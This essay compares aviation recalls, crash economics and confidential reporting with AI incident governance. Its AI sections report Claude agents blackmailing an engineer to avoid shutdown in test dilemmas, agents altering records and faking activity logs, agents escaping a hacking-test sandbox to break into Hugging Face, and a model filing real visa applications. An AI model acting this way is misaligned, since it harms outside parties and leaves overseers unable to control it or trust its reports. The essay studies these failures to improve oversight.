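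Going back to the previous software fixed most of the aircraft and took a few hours, according to the news aggregator Particle.news. Others needed a replacement computer. Airbus soon reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. EASA later replaced the emergency order with a directive that clarified the requirements and gave operators other ways to meet them.

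Unlike Boeing, Airbus learned of the fault from a flight that landed, and it had an earlier version of the software to return to. MCAS had been part of the MAX from the start, so Boeing had to design a replacement and show that it was safe. The A320 case is also a warning that fixes can introduce new faults, because the update that caused the trouble was presumably meant to improve the aircraft.

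### Recalling an AI model

Many AI models are hosted, meaning they run on computers the developer controls and people use them over the internet. The developer can change or withdraw a hosted model for every user within hours. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and restored an earlier version, much as Airbus did. A hosted model is easier to correct than a fleet in this respect, because the developer does not have to wait for hundreds of airlines to find mechanics.

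A developer that has released the weights for anyone to download, however, can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the old copies or make people stop using them. It may not know who has them, and it has no equivalent of the list of owners and operators to whom the FAA sent its emergency directive.

Speed is also of little use if the developer does not know what to change. It can restore an old version, as OpenAI did, but that version may have its own faults or lack abilities that users now depend on. Otherwise, it has to retrain the model. A software engineer can often rewrite one function of a program without changing the rest, but retraining adjusts weights that also produce the model's other behavior, so correcting one fault may create another. The correction may also work only in situations like those used in the training.

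### Training that passes the test

Anthropic has studied this last problem in its own Claude models. In 2025 its researchers put AI agents into fictional dilemmas, and some chose to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers call such behavior misaligned, meaning that the model pursues something other than what its developers intended. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the Claude 4 models did this and which kinds of training would stop it.

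They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no software tools. This had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent. As with the MAX, a protection developed for an earlier kind of system worked less well after the system changed.

The researchers then gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They counted the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

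| Extra training | Tokens | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two kinds of training scored equally well on these tests. But training on similar dilemmas mostly taught Claude to do well on the matching test, and did not reduce misbehavior in separate, automated audits. The advice training performed best in a broader audit, although it used far less text and never put the AI itself in a dilemma.

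Kutasov and colleagues consider training on the matching test risky because it can make a problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. They had seen this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem fixed, much as de Havilland trusted a cabin section that its earlier test had strengthened.

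Other training also carried over. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a further experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is encouraging because later training could have undone the improvement.

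The results are strong evidence that a fix can work beyond the cases used to teach it, but not that it will work in every case that matters. Anthropic later looked for failures in other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a limited range of failures. They cannot rule out situations in which Claude would take harmful action on its own, and they consider aligning superintelligent AI an unsolved problem.

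### When the next model arrives

AI developers also replace their models much faster than manufacturers replace aircraft. Fifty years separated the first 737 from the MAX, while Anthropic moved from Claude 4 to Claude 4.6 in less than a year. Each new model may have different weights, so a correction to the old weights does not automatically carry over. A new model with new abilities or tools may also fail in ways the old one could not.

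A developer can still reuse the training material and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic applied their methods to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onward and saw improvements. Reusing them for each new model is closer to the tank test that British regulators required for each new cabin after the Comet crashes than to an airworthiness directive.

The tank test worked on later aircraft because pressure fatigues metal in much the same way whatever the design. AI researchers do not yet have an equally well-understood cause of failure to test for. Most of the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* used small and medium-sized models, and the researchers have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale. They warn that current techniques may become less effective as models become more capable.

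## What fatal crashes cost Boeing and the airlines

A regulator can order a company to fix a dangerous fault, but the company may also fix it to avoid losing business. After a crash, passengers may avoid the airline, and airlines may stop buying the aircraft. If these losses are large enough, managers will pay to prevent the next crash without an order. Economists have measured the losses mainly through share prices, and their results test the fifth condition, that someone makes the fix happen.

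### Finding a crash in a share price

A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn, so it should fall when a crash makes them expect less. It also moves every day for unrelated reasons. Researchers use event studies to try to separate the effect of one event from those other movements.

Researchers measure how closely a company's share price followed the market before the crash. They use this to predict the share's return (its percentage change in value) for each day around the crash. They subtract the predicted return from the actual return to get the abnormal return, then add up the abnormal returns over a few days.

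The following example uses invented numbers for a share that usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | +0.5% | +0.6% | +0.6% | 0.0% |
| Day of the crash | −2.0% | −2.4% | −6.4% | −4.0% |
| After the crash | −0.5% | −0.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Total | −2.0% | −2.4% | −7.4% | −5.0% |

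The share price fell 7.4%, but the falling market accounts for 2.4 points of that. The researchers would attribute the other 5 points to the crash. For a company worth $10 billion before the crash, that is a loss of about $500 million in market value. Some of the loss could be due to other news about the company on the same days, and investors' first estimate of the damage may be wrong.

### What airlines lose

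Insurers pay most of the direct costs of a crash, but an airline cannot insure itself against losing passengers. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) estimated how far demand for U.S. airlines fell below its expected level after crashes between 1960 and 1985. It found little or no loss of demand before the government deregulated airlines in 1978, and only weak evidence of a loss afterward.

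The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, reports an estimate that an airline loses 10–15% of one month's traffic after a fatal crash. He notes that the effect may be larger, because the airline may cut its fares to keep passengers. Researchers in Taiwan found that an airline lost about 22% of its monthly traffic for two and a half months. Other Taiwanese airlines also lost about 5% of their traffic for a time, so some passengers were avoiding flying altogether.

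Borenstein and Zimmerman also ran an event study and found that the average crash took about $4.5 million off the airline's share value. This loss was statistically significant but very small compared with the total cost to society. For a crash that killed 100 people, it would come to $45,000 per death.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that an airline's shares fell significantly only when the airline was at fault for the crash. If crashes hurt careful and careless airlines equally, the penalty would give neither a reason to improve. A 1987 Cato Institute summary of such research suggests two reasons for the fall: insurers charge more if a crash makes another seem more likely, and no policy covers lost customer goodwill.

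In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein found large movements in airline shares after accidents but thought these reflected the shares' use as short-term investments. They thought the costs markets impose give airlines no direct motive to become safer. A brief fall in share price caused by nervous traders would worry managers less than a lasting loss of passengers.

### What manufacturers lose

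A manufacturer might have more to fear, because a design fault could affect every aircraft it hopes to sell. Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, studied 76 crashes between 1966 and 1981, including 19 in which the manufacturer was at fault. When a fatal crash raised doubts about an aircraft's structure, the manufacturer lost an average of $21.3 million in share value. Chalk concluded that regulation and lawsuits could not explain the whole loss, so customers' reactions probably explained some of it.

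Investors also seem to revise their view as they learn more about a crash's cause. *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) found that the manufacturer's shares typically had an abnormal fall of nearly half a percent after an accident. The shares kept drifting down for weeks if the manufacturer might have been at fault, but recovered otherwise.

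A more recent study, *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025), calculated the average abnormal returns for eight nonfatal events at Boeing in the first half of 2024. The first was on January 5, when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight.

| Company | Three days | Seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | −3.7% | −6.3% |
| Airbus | +2.1% | +3.9% |
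| Embraer | +2.5% | +3.6% |
| 55 airlines (not statistically significant) | −0.5% | −0.8% |

Investors apparently expected Boeing's rivals to win some of its customers. Airlines that flew mostly Boeing aircraft also lost value, while those with few or none gained. The size of Boeing's loss is less certain than it appears in the table. Four of the events happened between March 1 and March 11, so the researchers counted some of the same bad trading days more than once. They used statistical tests designed for overlapping events, but the tests do not remove the double counting from the average.

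*The “Blowout Effect”* (2025) looks only at the January blowout. Nineteen aviation companies lost a combined $27 billion in market value, and every airline in the sample fell in value although none was at fault. The two studies used different samples, so they may not conflict. But if the second is right, investors distinguished less between companies that were at fault and companies that weren't than the results for Airbus and Embraer suggest.

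### Boeing's bill for the MAX

The second MAX crash, in March 2019, cost Boeing far more than any of these averages would imply. The company lost almost $28 billion in market value in two days, according to the trade site AirlineRatings, and Fortune (2019) put the loss that week at almost $27 billion. These figures aren't adjusted for general market movement, but Witting (2020), an event study of the two MAX crashes, also found negative reactions for manufacturers and airlines. Boeing's shares rose slightly, to $377.14, on the day the FAA grounded the MAX.

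Norwegian Air had already said it would claim compensation, and one analyst thought payments and repairs might cost Boeing as much as $1 billion. Boeing's market value had fallen by much more than that, and the eventual cost was closer to the size of that fall. In January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion, including $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines. A year later it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Most of this was compensation for airlines, so it overlaps with the earlier total, but $500 million was for the families of the people who died. Airlines canceled more than 600 MAX orders in 2020, though they would have canceled some of these anyway because of the pandemic.

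Regulators ordered the grounding that caused most of these costs. Boeing would have lost much less if airlines had been free to keep flying the MAX, even if passengers disliked it. The case is therefore weak evidence that markets can enforce safety without a regulator.

The financial penalty also did not prevent the second crash. Boeing's shares fell after Lion Air flight 610 crashed, but by early March 2019 they had reached a record high. Investors, like the FAA, seem to have trusted the temporary fix.

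Even a company that foresaw the full penalty might have kept the MAX flying. If the chance of another crash before the fix was about 3%, in line with the FAA's estimate, a $20 billion penalty meant an expected loss of $600 million. The later grounding cost Boeing roughly $900 million a month, so even a month on the ground would have looked too expensive by this crude calculation, which leaves out the value of the passengers' lives.

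Defenders of market discipline can reply that financial penalties mainly influence later designs. The two MAX crashes were only about four and a half months apart, and Boeing had settled the plane's design years before. Managers who remember an $18 billion bill have good reason to give the next flight-control system a second sensor. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe the crashes that a more careful design prevented.

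Boeing's record in 2024 is some evidence against the idea that losses from crashes lead a manufacturer to improve safety. After the blowout, FAA auditors ran 89 checks on production of the MAX, and Boeing failed 33, according to Cró and colleagues. These were failures of manufacturing rather than design, but the losses of 2019 should have given Boeing a reason to improve both.

### What a penalty needs

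In Savage's simple model of safety spending, an airline's expected cost is what it spends on prevention plus the chance of a crash multiplied by what a crash would cost it. The airline minimizes this total by spending on prevention until another dollar would save less than a dollar in expected crash costs.

An airline counts only its own losses when it decides whether to buy a safety improvement. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a $30 million improvement would lower the chance of a crash by one percentage point. If a crash would cost the airline $1 billion, the improvement is worth $10 million to the airline, which will not buy it. If the crash would cost society as a whole $5 billion, the improvement is worth $50 million to society, and someone should require the airline to buy it.

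The company's own loss also depends on whether people see the failure. Everyone hears about a crash, but passengers cannot see an airline cutting back on maintenance, and it may do so for years before anything happens. People also have to know which company to blame, as investors did in Mitchell and Maloney's study. Customers need another company to switch to, and they are more likely to switch if they can tell it is safer. Savage thinks most airlines offer similar safety because passengers would not notice, or pay for, anything better.

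Finally, the threat of a huge loss has little effect on a company that can't pay for it. An airline close to bankruptcy has almost nothing left to lose, so it may save money on safety now and leave its creditors and victims to bear the cost of a crash.

### Customers after the AI break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organizations' computer systems. Anthropic reported four such incidents between July 30 and September 9, all during tests. Blame was easy to assign because the developer had built the model and was running the tests. Assigning blame will be harder when a customer's agent causes harm while using another company's software.

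Business customers can usually change AI models more easily than an airline can change aircraft, which takes years of deliveries and pilot training. But customers who left Anthropic for OpenAI would have been moving to another developer with break-ins of its own, and they had no equivalent of a crash rate to compare the two.

Anthropic's sales do not show an obvious loss of customers. Its revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous three months, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That growth was slow by the company's standards, which Mowshowitz blames on stronger competition, unpopular new models, customers' concerns about data retention and possibly the season. He does not list the break-ins as a cause. The quarter ended three weeks after the last of the four disclosures, so customers with contracts had little time to leave.

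If customers objected to Anthropic keeping their data, they were penalizing it for keeping records that investigators may need. A dispute with the American government shows more clearly that a developer can lose business for reasons other than unsafe products. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later warned investors that the dispute might lead other customers to delay purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

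### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic sold its first public shares in November 2026 at $83 each. They rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported. An earlier private funding round had valued it at $965 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Investors may still have cared about the break-ins.

The first-day rise cannot show this, because investors had known about the incidents for more than two months and the $83 price already reflected whatever they thought of them. The rise measures only how much more buyers would pay than the company charged for its shares.

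An ordinary event study would compare Anthropic's share price before and after July 30. That is also impossible, because its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the stock had no public market before the offering. The increase in value since the private round can't isolate the effect of the incidents, because investors were also responding to rapid growth and to enthusiasm for AI in general. The incidents could have reduced Anthropic's value by 2% without the loss being visible in these figures, and that loss, about $35 billion, would be more than Boeing lost in the two days after the second MAX crash.

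For AI developers that aren't publicly listed, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might be a rough substitute for share prices. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's value fell about 4% on the news of its third-quarter revenue. Someone could look for a similar fall after each disclosure, although a small number of bettors could distort the result. Listed developers have a share price, but a company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, earns most of its money from other products, so only a very large effect would be visible.

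### Losses too large to pay

Anthropic could pay for an accident like Boeing's. Mowshowitz reports that it has $131 billion on hand, about seven times Boeing's estimate of the grounding's cost. But its money would not cover the worst outcomes described in its prospectus, which include existential risks to humanity. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. American nuclear operators face a similar difficulty and share some of their insurance.

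An insurer can encourage caution over smaller accidents by charging careless developers more. But once a possible loss exceeds everything a company and its insurers could pay, the company would pay no more if the loss were ten times larger. The financial incentive to prevent failures is therefore weakest for those that would do the most harm.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote far less about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, because a prospectus is written for investors. He argues that AI needs a second prospectus, written for the public. That would tell people more about the harm they might suffer, but it would not by itself make developers pay for that harm.

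A heavy penalty could also make failures harder to learn from. An airline cannot hide a crash, but an AI developer may be the first, and sometimes the only one, to discover a break-in from its own logs. If customers and investors punish developers that report break-ins, other developers have a reason not to report theirs.

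## Confidential reporting after the crash of TWA Flight 514

A company may keep a failure quiet to protect its sales, but it may also fail to share a warning because nobody has arranged to pass it on. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia. Six weeks earlier, the same misunderstanding had nearly led another airline's crew to hit the same mountain. The American authorities then created a confidential reporting system, which has since collected more than two million reports. It is the best-known attempt to meet the fourth condition, that people report failures and share them.

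### One misunderstanding, two crews

On December 1, 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 was flying to Washington National Airport when heavy snow stopped landings there, and the captain diverted to Dulles. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the Boeing 727 was in cloud at 7,000 feet, about 44 miles from Dulles, when the controller cleared it for an approach to runway 12. "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," the captain said, and the first officer started down to 1,800 feet.

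That altitude was safe only much nearer the runway. The minimum safe altitude at the aircraft's position was 3,400 feet. The plane hit the western slope of Mount Weather, about 25 miles from Dulles, and all 92 people on board died.

The pilots assumed that the controller would give them a minimum altitude if they needed one, while the controller assumed that they were navigating for themselves and would avoid the ground. The approach chart added to the confusion because its overhead view showed the 3,400-foot minimum, but its side view covered only the last six miles and showed 1,800 feet. The investigators found that the captain noticed the higher figure but decided that it did not apply to the part of the route he was flying (FAA, 2022).

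Six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at night on the same approach and discovered it only after landing. The pilots reported it through United's new internal program, and the airline warned all its pilots. But NASA's *ASRS*, a paper arguing for confidential reporting, explains that the industry had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

The NTSB also found that the FAA had known for several years that pilots and controllers were misinterpreting air traffic terms, and that its delay in resolving the confusion contributed to the crash. A reporting system cannot make a regulator act on what it already knows, but a notice about this particular approach could have alerted TWA's pilots to the danger even if the FAA had done nothing.

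### Why NASA collects the reports

About five months after the crash, the FAA invited pilots, controllers and others to report problems to it, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *‘Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding’*. But a pilot who reported a mistake would be admitting it to the agency that could suspend the pilot's license. The FAA recognized that this would discourage people from reporting, so it asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to run the program instead. The FAA paid for the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which opened on April 15, 1976.

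Anyone involved in aviation can send a report online or by mail. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. The staff, many of whom are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, may phone the reporter to clarify a detail. They then remove everything that could identify the reporter. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form with the reporter's name, returns it to the reporter and destroys the original report. Reports that the analysts select for fuller study enter a public database without names.

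The reporter needs the strip because filing a report can prevent a penalty. The FAA may still find that someone broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a license if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person was unqualified or incompetent;
- the FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

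These rules now cover mistakes like the United crew's. They would not have protected the TWA pilots, had they survived, because they exclude accidents, which go to the NTSB. The ASRS exists mainly for near misses and for hazards that someone noticed in time. These may leave no wreckage and cause no public alarm, so the authorities might never hear of them unless the person who made the mistake reports it.

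### From a report to a repair

According to NASA's *Program Outputs*, the ASRS has no authority to order a repair. When a report describes a hazard, the staff notify whoever can deal with it. They issue alert bulletins for urgent matters and "For Your Information" notices for less urgent ones, and they discuss selected cases with the FAA and others in a monthly teleconference.

Many of the resulting fixes are small. In 2023, after a notice about confusing markings, Los Angeles International Airport said it would enlarge a painted X on a closed area of pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Another notice led the FAA to correct a discrepancy between pilots' and controllers' charts. Either fault could have remained for years if each pilot who noticed it had assumed someone else would report it.

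The system has grown greatly. *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account, counted 1,464 reports and 130 alert bulletins in the program's first quarter, about one alert for every 11 reports. By April 2026 the totals were over 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, about one alert for every 280 reports, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although in February 2026 it received only 8,846 and issued 36 alerts. Most reports lead to no alert of their own, but researchers can still use them to look for patterns. Pilots at every airline can also read selected reports in NASA's monthly newsletter, whereas United's internal warning never reached pilots outside the company.

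### Reports without rates

The ASRS cannot show whether flying is becoming safer. In 2023 it received about 106,000 reports, over 50% more than in 2020, and NASA called the increase a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. But NASA had received about 108,000 in 2019, before the pandemic reduced air travel, so much of the increase was probably due to the recovery in flying. Even an increase that more flying didn't explain could mean either that people were making more mistakes or that they were more willing to admit them.

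Voluntary reports are good evidence that a hazard exists but poor evidence of how common it is. To calculate a rate, analysts would need to know what share of errors people report, and this share varies. The FAA notes that some people have never heard of the ASRS and others report only what seems serious. Someone who has broken a rule has an extra reason to file. In February 2026 airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of the reports and controllers sent 3%, but this doesn't show that pilots make 18 times as many mistakes. The details in reports can also be unreliable. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence.

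It is hard to tell how much the reporting system has improved safety, partly because other changes also followed the TWA crash. The FAA ordered airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, which alert pilots who are too close to the ground, and told controllers to state altitude restrictions. The side view on approach charts also became clearer. The FAA credits the warning systems and their successors with helping to cut crashes into terrain from one in every three million flights to less than one in 20 million. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

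### What the law asks of AI developers

AI has several public collections of incidents, but none is quite like the ASRS. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and includes events that nearly caused harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that draws cases from the news and counts only actual harm. These collections can miss failures that only a developer has seen. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking AI near misses. They also cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Developers may therefore need people to report problems, as pilots do, even if they log everything their models do.

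Several governments now require some reports by law. The European Union has separate rules for AI systems in high-risk uses, such as medical devices, and for the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice explains how developers of those models can meet their duty to report. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but sets a much shorter reporting deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

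| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | No |
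| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Only as background to a serious incident |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services | Only the deception |
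| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers; the public may also report | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Only the deception |

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, which might uncover incidents that a developer missed or chose not to report.

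These laws send reports to governments, and other developers may learn little from them. California exempts the reports from its public-records laws and will publish an anonymized annual summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027. TWA's crash came six weeks after United's near miss, so a yearly summary would very likely have come too late to warn TWA.

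The laws also rely on the developer knowing about the incident. When people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, its developer may never hear how it fails. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore calls for reports from every company involved in putting a model to use. It also argues that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting.

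### A breach below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The breach had not killed or injured anyone, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Legislators had narrowed the law before passing it, and an analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

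The exclusion for tests may not apply here, because the law exempts a model's deception of its developer only in a test designed to elicit that deception, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. Outside investigators later found that some agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But the law requires a report only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company could still argue that it had nothing to report. Pilots don't face this legal question when deciding whether to write to NASA, because the ASRS accepts reports of any safety problem, however minor.

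The EU's rules worked a little better. OpenAI notified the authorities, but the rules did not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learned, according to Zaheed Kara's GovAI policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The public learned of the breach because the companies disclosed it. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found the first three of the break-ins it disclosed that summer, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). This is good evidence that sharing helps AI developers, since one company's disclosure led another to discover similar failures it had overlooked.

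OpenAI also let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had detected something irregular in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company had investigated or fixed the problem. Investigators under Annex 13, the international rules for air accidents, would not normally accept such limits from an airline.

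### Proposals for wider reporting

Kara makes seven recommendations for closing these gaps:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell which agent was responsible for an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
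6. Try out safe harbors, which protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's law. The safe harbor resembles the ASRS, but Kara would make reports of near misses mandatory, while NASA's system is voluntary. A mandate would bring in reports from companies that would otherwise stay silent, though their lawyers might keep those reports as short and guarded as the law allows. NASA regards voluntary reports as a complement to mandatory ones, and AI may need both. Developers could be required to report serious events, while their employees could report smaller problems in confidence to an organization with no power to punish anyone.

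The federal government began to act in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two months. The model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found the real form on a State Department website. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the task force told an official to design a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents.

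The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises the limits or safeguards its operator set. The incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. A control near miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. These definitions are much broader than California's, and the Hugging Face breach would easily fit them. The guidance also recommends that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and investigate the underlying cause before restarting a system.

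The guidance is voluntary, but Representative Nathaniel Moran has introduced a bill that would require companies building the most advanced models to report. They would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce about safety incidents, security breaches and any dangerous abilities they find, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that in November Moran became a co-chair of a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to promote bipartisan legislation.

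A shorter deadline helps only if developers notice their failures. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. SB 53 counts its 15 days from discovery, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, so a similar deadline would not have shortened most of the delay. The ASRS counts its ten days from when a person knew or should have known of the violation. A similar rule for AI would give developers a reason to read their logs promptly, although regulators would have to decide how soon a careful company should have noticed a failure.

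In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that members of both parties in Congress have also proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents. The idea builds on an earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration created without legislation. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have established that board in law, within the Department of Homeland Security, but Congress did not pass it. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025. A new board will be harder to dismantle if Congress establishes it by statute.

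### What a candid report could cost

Companies have reasons to resist candid reporting. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Those details would help other developers prevent the next incident, but also help a plaintiff or prosecutor build a case. OpenAI faces this risk because California's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

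The FAA could solve this problem for pilots fairly simply, because the penalties it promised not to impose were its own. AI developers fear private lawsuits and prosecutors in many states as well as regulators. No single agency can promise to protect developers from all of these, so a similar safe harbor for AI would need legislation.

Trade secrets also make confidential reporting harder for AI developers. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands by removing a name, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a report that mentions an unusual training method might reveal which company wrote it and tell competitors how its models work. California's secrecy rules reduce this risk but also limit what other developers can learn. A better compromise would be to share the cause and the fix while withholding details of the model. OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in software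 that connected their test environment to the internet, and the company could warn others about the flaw without explaining how it trained the agents.

Some details could also help attackers. Criminals can use a report of a new software flaw until someone repairs it, so the company that can repair it should hear about it before the public does. The ASRS likewise sends its alerts to those who can correct a hazard. This approach is harder to apply to a flaw in a model's behavior. If a certain kind of instruction makes several companies' models misbehave, there may be no quick repair, and a warning detailed enough to help developers may also help attackers.

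Finally, immunity could protect a negligent company. The FAA limits this danger by excluding deliberate violations, crimes, accidents and people with recent violations. It is harder to decide whether a mistake was inadvertent when a company makes it. OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters for its hacking test but did not intend its agents to attack anyone outside. A legislature could avoid some disputes about intent by denying protection whenever an incident harms an outsider, much as the FAA excludes accidents. OpenAI would then have had no immunity for the Hugging Face breach, but it could have had immunity for reporting any harmless warning signs it detected in May, when other developers still had several weeks to check their own tests.

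## Anesthesia, and the hospitals that copied aviation

Medicine has its own versions of aviation's incident reports, checklists and accident investigators, so it shows whether learning from accidents works in another field. Anesthesiologists are the usual example of success, but hospitals that applied the same methods more widely have achieved much less.

An anesthesiologist makes a patient unconscious for an operation and keeps the patient alive until it is over. The drugs often paralyze the muscles, so a machine has to breathe for the patient through a tube in the windpipe. If a hose comes loose, the patient cannot gasp or complain, and brain damage can begin within minutes. Such an accident harms one person, and the people who must learn from it are unhurt. Operations are so common that the same mistakes recur, giving doctors many chances to learn from them.

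### Studying mistakes that did no harm

For about 20 years, researchers who studied anesthesia safety mostly examined deaths. In 1978 Jeffrey Cooper, a biomedical engineer in Boston, and his colleagues instead asked anesthesiologists about critical incidents, meaning errors and failures that could have led directly to harm, whether or not they did. The method came from a psychology program that the US Army Air Forces ran during the Second World War, according to *Critical incidents in a tertiary care clinic for internal medicine*.

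Cooper's team held 47 interviews at one teaching hospital and collected descriptions of 359 preventable incidents. Of these, 82% involved human error and only 14% were outright equipment failures. Often a breathing hose had disconnected, or someone had accidentally changed the gas flow or picked up the wrong syringe.

The researchers found that badly designed equipment had contributed to many of the human errors, as had inexperience, haste, distraction and poor communication, so the figures were not just a reason to tell anesthesiologists to be more careful. Redesigning a hose connector so that it no longer comes apart easily protects patients even when their anesthesiologist is tired, just as a warning system protects passengers when a pilot forgets to lower the landing gear.

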